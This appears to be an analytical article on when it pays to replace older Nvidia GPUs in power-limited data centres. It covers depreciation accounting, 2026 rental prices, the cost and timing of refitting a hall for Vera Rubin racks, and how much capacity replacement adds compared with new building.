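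Replacement pays only while tokens sell for well above what they cost to produce. Suppose enough Rubin racks are powered elsewhere to push the price of tokens down to Rubin's own cost, so that a megawatt of Rubin earns $1,064 an hour. At an efficiency ratio of 2, a megawatt of GB200s then earns $532 an hour, or $452 after paying for electricity. Replacing the GB200s would double the owner's revenue, but the new hardware and its electricity would cost the full $1,064. Replacement would be worthwhile only at a ratio above about 13, where the GB200s would earn less than the $80 an hour their electricity costs.

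Nvidia's yearly releases also make each replacement harder to justify. The ownership cost of $3.57 is based on several years of use. If the owner expects to scrap the hardware after half that time, and can't sell it for much, K roughly doubles. A GB200 GPU would then have to earn more than $3.68 an hour to be worth replacing at a ratio of 2. Owners may therefore save money by skipping a generation.

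### Five or six years in the accounts

None of these calculations uses the hardware's value in the owner's books, but the public argument about how long GPUs last is mostly about those books. Doubling a chip's write-off period halves the yearly charge against profit, although nothing about the chip has changed, as Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*

Cooper (2026) says in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that the largest cloud companies used to write servers off over three or four years and now use five or six. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) gives the periods for smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs.

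| Company | Write-off period for servers |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft | 6 years |
| Amazon | 6 years, but 5 for some equipment since early 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers |
| CoreWeave | 6 years |
| Lambda | 5 years |
| Nebius | 4 years |

Amazon shortened its depreciation period because of the pace of AI development, in the same reporting season that Meta lengthened its own. Critics see the difference as evidence that companies choose whichever number suits them. Cooper replies that accounting rules base the period on how long a particular company expects to use its equipment, and two companies can have different plans for the same server. A company that overestimates how long it will use its equipment also has to correct its accounts eventually. Amazon recorded charges of about $920 million when it decided to retire some equipment early.

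The investor Michael Burry thinks the depreciation periods are much too long. He estimates that the big technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

### The case for short lives

*AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 post by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that old GPUs will find buyers but argues that prices will be too low to justify a lifespan of five or six years. Demand for used chips is small compared with Nvidia's sales of more than $115 billion a year, and many of the companies with the power and cooling to run old chips are trying to get rid of their own. Each new generation also lowers what buyers will pay for the previous one.

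Kshirsagar concluded from rental prices that renters were paying little more than the cost of keeping the chips on. The price of an H100 had peaked at over $8 an hour, but by December 2025 it was $2.10, and an A100 was $1.35.

That conclusion doesn't fit the cost of electricity. A rack of 32 Hopper GPUs draws about 40 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, which rises to 1.75 at a PUE of 1.4. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each GPU costs 14 cents an hour, a fifteenth of the rent. For a large operator, even the full cost of ownership was lower than the rent. Patel and Nishball put the GB200's cost at 1.6 times the H100's, which implies about $1.15 an hour for the H100.

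Kshirsagar's other argument is stronger. He wrote that the owner of a data centre short of power has to compare the revenue per kilowatt of old and new chips. That is the right comparison for such a site, and it means that an H100 that earns well over the cost of its electricity can still be worth replacing.

The usual replies don't address this comparison. Duffy, in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, quotes Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, saying that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Both statements may be true, but as Rajgopal points out, the fact that a chip still works doesn't prove that its owner accounted for it correctly or that it was a good investment.

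### What happened to rents in 2026

H100 rents rose in 2026 even though Blackwell spread quickly that year. Kshirsagar had expected H100s in power-limited data centres to become uneconomical at any rent once Blackwell was widely available.

The price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Some customers renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the hourly price on the trading platform Ornn reached $3.28 in September, up 22 per cent in a month.

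For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for renting an H100, but only $2.74 in an index of actual transactions. Rental prices clearly rose over the year, and 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) put the H100's increase at nearly 60 per cent by November.

A100 prices held up too, though the evidence is thinner. The average A100 price on Akash, a marketplace for computing time, was $1.49 an hour in early November, slightly above Kshirsagar's figure from a different source. Chips older than the A100 have done worse. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups chips by release date. The median posted price of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

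These rents are strong evidence against a three-year economic life for the H100, which came out in 2022. They are weaker evidence about newer chips, because the rise came from a shortage. According to 정, companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell or Rubin GPUs turned to H100s. SemiAnalysis says a jump in memory prices also made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned purchases. Some analysts cited by 星島日報 attribute the rise to tighter credit, which would also make it harder to buy new hardware.

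By late November the shortage of the newest chips seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. According to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), The Information reported that multi-year contract prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. SpaceX cut its rental price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, although Elon Musk said prices for large training clusters were still rising.

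财联社 attributes the fall to new US export controls, which left more chips in the American market, and to higher financing costs and slow data-centre construction, which reduced demand for them. If construction delays leave chips with nowhere to be installed, owners of existing sites may be able to buy them cheaply. That would lower K, but the rents the new chips can earn are also falling.

### H100s against B300s, per megawatt

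EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives prices for 28 November that allow a direct test of Kshirsagar's argument about revenue per kilowatt. Short-term rents alone would overstate the case for new chips, because the hardware has to pay for itself over years. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the hourly price of an H100 on a five-year contract is 60 per cent of the price on a one-month contract. For a B300, it is 54 per cent. These are analysts' estimates from August and September, and nobody is obliged to trade at them.

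| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per GPU per hour, 28 November | $2.95 | $10.85 |
| All-in power per GPU | 1.75 kW | about 2.1 kW |
| Rent per megawatt per hour | $1,690 | $5,210 |
| Rent per megawatt per hour, scaled to five-year contracts | $1,010 | $2,800 |

On the five-year figures, replacing H100s with B300s brings in about $1,790 more per megawatt per hour. If B300s cost as much to own as GB300s, K is about $1,050, so the replacement pays before counting any refitting costs. At these prices, Kshirsagar is right about a power-limited site, even though H100 rents rose in the year after he wrote.

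The result is sensitive to price changes. The owner would do better to keep the H100s if the B300's five-year price fell by just over a quarter and the H100's stayed the same. The reported fall in multi-year prices in November was larger, though 财联社 doesn't say which chips it applied to.

Replacing A100s with H100s, by contrast, wouldn't pay. If the ratio of all-in power to chip rating is the same for both GPUs, an A100 needs about 1 kilowatt. At Akash's prices, a megawatt of A100s then earns about $1,490 an hour and a megawatt of H100s about $1,560. The extra $70 an hour wouldn't come close to covering the cost of the newer GPUs.

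Many owners can't replace their hardware immediately, even when it would pay to do so. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers have renewed H100 contracts through 2028, and an operator can't remove a machine it has promised to a customer. Lenders impose limits too. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's credit agreements forbid it to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, and that its lenders assume the GPUs lose all their value evenly over six years.

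### Moving old chips to lighter work

An owner can often earn more from an old chip by moving it to different work. SiliconANGLE describes a sequence in which a GPU trains models for two years, answers users in real time for the next two, and runs less urgent batch jobs in years five and six.

The training stage may last longer than that. Epoch AI measured how long after a chip's release developers still used it to train one of the ten largest models of the day. For Nvidia's V100 and later chips, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. These periods start at the chip's release, so a GPU bought two years later would have about two years of such work left.

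Ornn presents the best evidence that old GPUs can compete on smaller models. At September rents, it calculates the cost of a million output tokens when the GPU is always busy:

| GPU | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | gpt-oss-120b, 5.1 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 (estimated) | $0.12 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| H200 | $0.32 | $0.35 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

The A100's lead on gpt-oss-120b is probably exaggerated. At hourly rents of roughly $1.50 for an A100 and $3 for an H100, these costs imply that each produced 11 to 13 million tokens an hour. The H100 should have produced many more, because its arithmetic and memory are much faster. Ornn took the two results from different serving setups, and the H100's setup was probably less well tuned.

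The A100 is also cheap here because its rent is low. This helps a customer choosing which GPU to rent, but the owner of a power-limited site needs to know how much the A100 earns per megawatt.

Demand for A100s does look real. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 per cent, even though the number listed grew by 13 per cent. Ornn doesn't show that smaller open models caused the increase. It estimates that a five-year A100 contract costs 80 per cent as much per hour as a one-month contract. Buyers and sellers therefore seem to expect these chips to lose little of their value, even though the five-year contract would end more than eleven years after Nvidia announced them.

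Companies eventually retire older chips even from lighter work. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google retired its last P100s nine years after launch, Microsoft retired the V100 after eight, and both companies retired the K80 after about seven. The chips still worked, but Nvidia had stopped supporting the V100 in new versions of its software, so anyone who kept running one would gradually have lost access to newer programs.

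These companies retired chips later than they had assumed in their accounts, but that doesn't show that a six-year write-off is too cautious for a GB300. Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most of its income early. If so, charging equal depreciation every year makes the first years look too profitable, even if the assumed lifetime is correct.

### Token demand and supply

Rents can stay high only if demand for tokens keeps up with the new hardware. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continued for a year, demand would almost triple relative to supply.

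The two growth rates don't measure quite the same thing. Providers don't publish which models produce their tokens, and if small models produce the extra tokens, a tenfold increase needs far less than ten times the hardware. Many of the tokens are also input, which takes less computation to process. Epoch AI therefore treats growth in tokens as an imperfect proxy for demand, and estimates current demand at anywhere from 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell GPUs installed by the end of 2025 could serve between 500 million output tokens per second with very long prompts and 20 billion with short ones.

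The range includes both a shortage and a surplus, and 2026 had some of each. H100 rents rose for most of the year, as Epoch AI's trends would suggest, but the fall in contract prices in November shows that growing demand for tokens doesn't guarantee a buyer for every new GPU. Each GPU also needs financing and a building with power.

SemiAnalysis says that higher rents extend the economic life of existing GPUs. That is true where there is spare power, because an old chip's income stays above its running cost for longer. At a power-limited site, higher token prices shorten that life because they raise a new rack's income by more than an old one's, so (g − 1) × R_old passes K sooner. If Epoch AI is right about demand, the same GPU could have a longer life at a site with spare power and a shorter life at a power-limited one.

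During a severe shortage, however, the operator may not be able to get the new rack. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. A company that receives only a few racks in such a market will usually put them where there is spare power, so it can keep both generations running.

### Huawei, where chips are scarcer than power

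Chinese operators face this chip shortage constantly. China has been adding power stations much faster than the United States, but US export controls restrict its access to Nvidia's best GPUs. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the two legal sources of Nvidia hardware, overseas rentals and cards that comply with the controls, are both running short. The black-market price of a B300 rack has reached $2.8 million.

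Huawei compensates for its weaker Ascend chips by using more of them, and more electricity, in systems such as the CloudMatrix 384. Suppose such a system needs three times as much energy as a GB200 rack for the same work. Matching one GB200 GPU would take an extra 3.7 kilowatts, which costs 30 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If that work sells for $4.00 an hour, the extra electricity is a minor expense. But at an American site with limited power, the same system would earn only a third as much from each megawatt, or about $710 an hour instead of $2,140.

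At a Huawei site with spare power, new chips should join the old ones instead of replacing them. An old Ascend chip is worth running as long as its income covers its electricity and repairs, even if a newer one is several times as efficient. Capping the chips' power, as operators do with Nvidia chips at sites with no spare power, also makes little sense. When chips are scarcer than power, the operator should run each one close to its limit and accept the larger electricity bill.

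## How fast data centres can be refitted and how much capacity that adds

Consider a hall with 10 megawatts for computing, full of air-cooled H100 servers. At 40 kilowatts a rack, it holds 250 racks and 8,000 GPUs. The owner wants to replace them with Vera Rubin racks and can't get any more power from the grid.

### The same 10 megawatts in 44 racks

Within the 10 megawatts, the hall can run 44 Vera Rubin racks at 227 kilowatts each, for a total of 3,168 GPUs. Supermicro allows 5 megawatts for every 1,152 GPUs, and at that ratio the hall would hold only 32 racks and 2,304 GPUs.

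The two counts differ because 44 racks use the entire 10 megawatts, while 32 racks draw about 7.3 megawatts and leave 2.7 for networking, storage and cooling. Supermicro doesn't itemise the 2.7 megawatts, but its blueprint covers everything from the cold plates to the cooling towers. If the hall's cooling plant has its own supply outside the 10 megawatts, the right number of racks is between 32 and 44.

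The figure of 8,000 H100s also leaves nothing for networking and storage. Setting aside the same 27 per cent would reduce it to about 5,800. On either basis, the refitted hall has about 40 per cent as many GPUs as before.

The table compares 8,000 H100s with 44 Vera Rubin racks, using Supermicro's figures for the new racks.

| | 8,000 H100s | 3,168 Rubin GPUs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 640 TB | about 910 TB | 1.4 |
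| Memory bandwidth | 27 PB/s | 70 PB/s | 2.6 |
| Peak arithmetic | 16 exaflops (8-bit) | 158 exaflops (4-bit) | 10 |

The real gain depends on the workload, and it can be far more than tenfold for the largest mixture-of-experts models. A factor of four is a cautious guess for a hall that serves a mix of models, and the examples below use it unless stated otherwise.

After the refit, 206 of the 250 rack positions are empty. About nine could hold coolant distribution units (CDUs), at one for every five racks, and others could hold storage and network equipment. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a reference design for Vera Rubin in which clusters of GPU racks share central networking, storage and CPU racks. That equipment could stand in the old air-cooled rows and use the existing air conditioning.

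Most of the floor would still be empty. This would waste little money, because floor space is cheap compared with power and chips, and the owner can fill it if the grid connection grows.

### What the builders have to change

The largest job is the pipework. Each rack needs 5.4 litres of coolant per second, so 44 racks need about 240. At 2 metres per second, a reasonable speed for a large pipe, that flow needs supply and return pipes each almost 40 centimetres across. A hall designed for air cooling has no route for them, and the obvious path above the racks is often full of cable trays. The owner also has to connect the CDUs to chillers or dry coolers outdoors, though existing chillers may be enough at first.

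Replacing 250 old racks with 44 new ones reduces the total load on the building, although each new rack is heavier. A GB200 NVL72 weighs about 1.4 tonnes, roughly twice as much as a rack of four H100 servers. Even if a Vera Rubin rack weighed 2 tonnes, 44 of them would weigh 88 tonnes, compared with about 170 for the old racks. The main difficulty is the concentrated load under each rack's feet, especially on a raised floor of removable tiles, and along the route from the loading dock. Steel plates or new supports under the 44 positions may be enough.

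The hall's total electrical load stays the same, so it can keep its main transformers, generators and batteries if they are in good condition, but the wiring to each rack must be replaced. On a three-phase supply at 480 volts, the voltage in the reference design, a 40-kilowatt rack draws about 48 amperes and a 227-kilowatt rack about 273. Some American halls distribute power at 208 volts, at which the 227-kilowatt rack would draw 630 amperes. These halls need new transformers or a new distribution system as well as thicker cables.

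To test the installation, engineers then flush the pipes, because debris can block the fine channels in a cold plate, and check them for leaks under pressure. They usually bring in load banks, large heaters that stand in for the computers, and run the power and cooling at full load. Each rack is worth millions of dollars, so it makes sense to connect the racks only after these tests. The racks then need their own burn-in, which may uncover faults in the backplane or in individual trays.

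Data Centre Magazine says that owners can expand quickly because engineers have already checked the reference design's electrical system and airflow in software. These checks should help most in a new hall, because a simulation of a standard layout can't show whether an old hall's cable trays are in the way.

### Months and millions

The best public figures for installation times come from CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company said in May 2025 that new hardware took about three months from delivery to start earning money. By late 2025, this had fallen to "within weeks". A refit would add to these times the building work needed to convert an old air-cooled hall.

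In 2024, xAI turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis into its Colossus 1 data centre in 122 days, by the company's count. According to Epoch AI, the site had its first 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and expanded to 200,000 in February 2025. This shows that builders can put liquid cooling into an existing building within months if they can spend freely. But the factory had no customers to move out, and xAI brought in gas turbines because the grid couldn't yet supply enough power.

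Meta took the opposite approach at Temple, Texas, where it reportedly demolished a half-built data centre of an older design and started again with one meant for AI.

Operators seldom publish the cost of a refit separately from their other construction spending. A new data centre commonly costs $10 million or more per megawatt, excluding computers, so $3 million per megawatt is a plausible guess for a refit that keeps the building and its main electrical equipment. The table assumes that cost and a six-month closure. The lost income is the five-year H100 rent of $1,010 per megawatt per hour, and the hardware cost of $984 comes from the earlier replacement rule.

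| Cost | Whole hall | Per megawatt per hour over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Building work | $30 million | $68 |
| Lost rent, minus electricity saved | $41 million | $93 |
| New hardware | $431 million | $984 |

The refit and the closure together add about a sixth to the cost of replacement. In the earlier comparison of H100s with B300s, a cost of this size would reduce the owner's gain but not eliminate it. Even if the building work cost twice as much, the GPUs would still account for most of the total.

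Doing the work in the wrong order can be expensive. New racks that arrive before the hall is ready cost their owner about $7 million a month while they sit in a warehouse. It is cheaper to keep the H100s running until the outdoor equipment and CDUs have arrived, and then close the hall.

After a closure, the refitted hall needs some time to make up the lost output:

catch-up time = months closed ÷ (k − 1)

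Here k is the efficiency ratio, written g in the replacement rule. A hall that was closed for six months makes up the lost output two months after it reopens if it then produces four times as much as before, or ten months after if it produces 1.6 times as much.

An owner could instead refit the hall in five blocks of 2 megawatts, which keeps at least four fifths of the old capacity running. If each block takes three months, the hall produces as much over the 15 months as the old hardware would have produced in 30 months at full power. Closing the whole hall for six months and then running all the new racks for nine produces 36 months' worth. Closing everything at once therefore produces more if the complete job takes less than seven and a half months and the owner can get all the racks at the same time. An owner with long contracts to honour may still prefer to refit in blocks.

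### Starting from a GB200 hall, and moving on to Kyber

A hall built for GB200 racks needs much less work. Ten megawatts can power 76 of these racks at 130 kilowatts each. The table compares the refits, using the 600 kilowatts that Nvidia announced for an earlier design of its Kyber rack.

| | H100 to Vera Rubin | GB200 to Vera Rubin | Vera Rubin to Kyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 250 to 44 | 76 to 44 | 44 to 16 |
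| GPUs | 8,000 to 3,168 | 5,472 to 3,168 | 3,168 to 2,304 |
| Main coolant pipes and CDUs | New | About 15% more capacity | Mostly reusable |
| Coolant branches to racks | New | Larger | Larger |
| Wiring to racks | New | Larger | 800-volt supply |

Vera Rubin needs the extra 15 per cent of liquid cooling because it has no fans. In Lenovo's GB300 rack, air removes 18 of the 136 kilowatts of heat. If the same proportion holds throughout the GB200 hall, its liquid loop removes about 8.7 of the 10 megawatts, and with Vera Rubin it would have to remove all 10. A hall with one spare coolant distribution unit for every seven in use could cover the difference, but it would then have no spares.

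The wiring needs more attention, because the power equipment made for the previous generation can't supply 227 kilowatts to a rack. If the new cables and branch pipes are ready in advance, the closure could plausibly last weeks instead of months. The closure would need to be short, because the gain is also smaller. A hall that closes for one month takes another seven weeks to make up the lost output at the efficiency ratio of 1.6 for ordinary chat speeds, and two weeks at the ratio of 3.2 for fast services.

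An owner who plans to run the GPUs at Max-Q needs connections for 52 Vera Rubin racks instead of 44, so it is best to decide whether to use Max-Q before laying the pipes.

Kyber would require another electrical refit, because it uses an 800-volt supply. How much other work it would need depends on how the owner designed the previous refit. Main pipes sized for 10 megawatts can serve either 44 racks from that refit or 16 Kyber racks, because the total heat is the same. But a branch pipe sized for 5.4 litres per second can't supply the 14 litres per second that a 600-kilowatt Kyber rack would need. An owner who expects to install Kyber should therefore fit large valves along the main pipes and leave empty floor beside the rows. Buying 800-volt equipment now would be harder to justify while Kyber's date and final power are uncertain.

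### Why new buildings take longer

The main advantage of a refit over a new hall is that the site already has power. If power were available for a new hall, building one would often be the better choice. Refitting 10 megawatts with hardware four times as efficient adds as much output as a new 7.5-megawatt hall with the same hardware, because the refit also removes the old machines' output. The new hall needs a quarter fewer GPUs, and its owner loses no income during construction. At $10 million per megawatt, the building would cost about $75 million, close to the refit's $71 million including the closure.

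New sites may have to wait years for grid power. The International Energy Agency addressed this delay in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that a data centre takes two or three years to build, while a high-voltage line or new substation takes roughly twice as long. A company that orders the building and the grid connection at the same time could therefore have a finished data centre without electricity for two or three years.

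*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large planned "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. That is an average of about 540 megawatts each, or more than fifty halls like the one in the example. O'Sullivan adds that in several major markets, announced data centres need more power than the entire local electricity system now supplies at peak demand. Not all of those sites can open on time, and some probably won't open at all.

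The queue of data centres waiting for grid connections is hard to measure. Enlit World reports an IEA figure of more than 2,500 gigawatts of waiting projects, but that includes wind farms, solar farms, batteries and other large users of electricity as well as data centres. Some developers also apply in several places for a project they intend to build only once.

Equipment is also in short supply. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* lists gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and other computer components as harder to get than a year earlier. Some American developers burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they then have to wait for turbines. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders of gas turbines for data centres rose 70 per cent in 2025, and cites an IEA estimate that 15 to 27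 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity could be supplying data centres by 2030.

A refit avoids the worst of these shortages because it keeps the hall's grid connection and large transformers. The operator still has to compete for pumps, switchgear and GPUs.

The bottlenecks are delaying individual sites, but they haven't led the IEA to expect less growth overall. O'Sullivan reports that the agency forecasts 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, with more than three quarters intended for AI servers. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the outlook puts all data centres' electricity use in 2030 at about 1,000 terawatt-hours. An earlier IEA projection, cited in September by Global Issues' *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide* (2026), was 950 terawatt-hours.

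### A fleet with no new power

Suppose all the world's AI data centres had to make do with the power they have. If their owners replace a fraction f of the hardware each year, measured by power, and the new hardware is k times as efficient, total output after the first year is multiplied by

(1 − f) + f × k = 1 + f(k − 1)

Replacing a fifth of the fleet with hardware four times as efficient gives 1.6, a 60 per cent increase with no extra electricity.

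| Share replaced in a year | Twice as efficient | 4 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| One fifth | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| One third | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

These figures exclude the output lost while data centres are closed for refitting. If every refit takes six months and the work proceeds steadily, a tenth of the fleet is closed at any time. Output then rises from 0.9 at the start of the year to 1.5 at the end, with an average of 1.2. The output lost to closures offsets much of the first year's gain.

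Growth also slows after the first year's 60 per cent. If the owners replace another fifth with the same hardware the next year, output rises from 1.6 to 2.2 times the original, an increase of only 38 per cent. After five years they have replaced everything, output is four times the original, and growth stops unless newer hardware has become available.

In the long run, the output of a fleet with fixed power can grow only as fast as new hardware improves. Replacing machines sooner gives a one-off gain by making the fleet younger. If tokens per megawatt improve by half each year, a fleet whose machines last five years produces about 52 per cent as much as one made up entirely of the newest hardware, and a fleet whose machines last three years produces about 70 per cent as much. Output from both fleets grows by 50 per cent a year. The three-year fleet produces about a third more than the five-year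 fleet, but its owners have to buy two thirds more hardware every year.

### How much old hardware there is to replace

AI capacity has grown so quickly that old hardware makes up little of it. If capacity triples every year and nobody retires anything, the total grows ninefold in two years, so hardware more than two years old makes up about 11 per cent of it.

Older hardware uses a larger share of the electricity than its share of computing capacity because it is less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, so computing per megawatt rose by a third each year. If efficiency improves at the same rate worldwide, tripling computing capacity in a year takes 2.25 times as much power. Hardware more than two years old then uses 1 ÷ 2.25², or about 20 per cent, of the electricity.

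Epoch AI's sales estimates allow a rough check of the model for the end of 2025. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 had the combined computing power of about 1.6 million H100s. All chips sold by the end of 2025 had that of about 20 million, so the older chips made up 8 per cent. The model's 11 per cent is a little high because sales grew faster than threefold a year during part of that time.

The older chips' power ratings add up to 1.4 gigawatts. All-in power for an H100 is about two and a half times its rating, and applying that multiple to the older chips gives 3.6 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, all 20 million H100 equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts, and the older chips would use about 16 per cent of that. This rough estimate is close to the model's.

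By replacing every chip from 2022 and 2023, owners could have reused at most those 3.6 gigawatts for new hardware at the end of 2025. That is about 7 per cent of the 50 gigawatts that the IEA's 93 large sites are due to have.

Getting new chips into service faster might have added more capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was running at the end of 2025 if chips took one quarter to start running after they were sold, and 12 million if they took two. Either way, the chips that were sold but not yet running, equivalent to 4 to 8 million H100s, had several times the computing power of all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023.

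Growth has slowed somewhat since then. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI also saw signs of a further slowdown, but these could have been due to chance. Its figures ran only to July, before Nvidia had recorded any Rubin sales, so buyers may have been waiting for the new generation.

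Supply has also improved outside Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That is more than the whole industry sold in 2022 and 2023 combined.

Old hardware provides an even smaller share of useful capacity. If Epoch AI's November growth rates, 2.6-fold a year for 8-bit computing and 4.6-fold a year for agentic inference, had held for two years, hardware more than two years old would provide 15 per cent of the computing but only 5 per cent of the agentic inference. If efficiency had also improved by a third a year, this older hardware would use about 26 per cent of the power.

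Replacing all the old hardware with the average machine from the past year would raise agentic capacity by about 38 per cent without using more power. Capacity actually grew by 360 per cent that year, mostly from new hardware added alongside the old.

### When replacement would overtake new building

New building adds more output than replacement as long as the fleet's power grows quickly. If power grows by a fraction n in a year, filling the new sites adds n × k to output, measured in units of the old hardware's output. Replacing a fraction f adds f(k − 1). Replacement therefore contributes more when

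n < f(k − 1) ÷ k

With f at one fifth and k at four, the threshold is 15 per cent. The threshold can't exceed f, however good the new hardware is, so owners who replace a fifth of their hardware each year will always add more capacity by building than by refitting if their power grows by more than 20 per cent.

Power for AI is growing much faster than that. If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency improves by a third, power nearly doubles each year. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, an average increase of about 25 per cent a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first comes from chip sales and the second from electricity use over a longer period. But if both are roughly right, growth has to slow a great deal before 2030.

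Even at 25 per cent, replacement would add as much capacity as new building only if owners replaced a third of the fleet each year with hardware four times as efficient. That is unlikely, because most machines in a growing fleet are young. Suppose instead that every machine runs for exactly five years and its power then goes to a new one.

| Growth in power per year | Share of new hardware, by power, that replaces old |
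|---|---|
| 95% | 4% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 0% | 100% |

At the present rate of growth in power, almost all new hardware goes into new sites, because there were so few machines five years ago that few are now due for replacement. Once growth falls to 15 per cent a year, half of new hardware replaces old machines. Each replacement also removes an old machine's output, so if new machines are four times as efficient, replacement adds more output than new building only when growth is below about 12 per cent. Average growth to 2030 in the IEA's forecast stays above 12 per cent, though growth could fall below that in the last years of the decade if most of it comes early.

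The shift of new hardware into old sites would come earlier if owners replaced machines sooner. With replacement after three years, half of new hardware would go into old sites at a growth rate of 26 per cent, close to the IEA's average. Fast-growing demand for tokens would delay this shift at sites with spare power, because old machines there would stay worth running for longer.

A shortage of chips is also a reason to build new data centres rather than refit old ones. A megawatt of new GPUs in an empty, powered hall adds its full output to total capacity. If those GPUs replace a megawatt of H100s that are a quarter as efficient, the net gain is only three quarters of that output, because the H100s' output is lost. If they replace GB200s and are 1.6 times as efficient, the net gain is three eighths.

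Power growth varies widely around the world average. Where the grid is full, growth is close to zero, and operators already have to replace hardware, improve software or generate power on site to produce more tokens. The owner of a 10-megawatt hall there can have Vera Rubin running within months if the racks are available, while a competitor's new site may wait until the 2030s for its substation.
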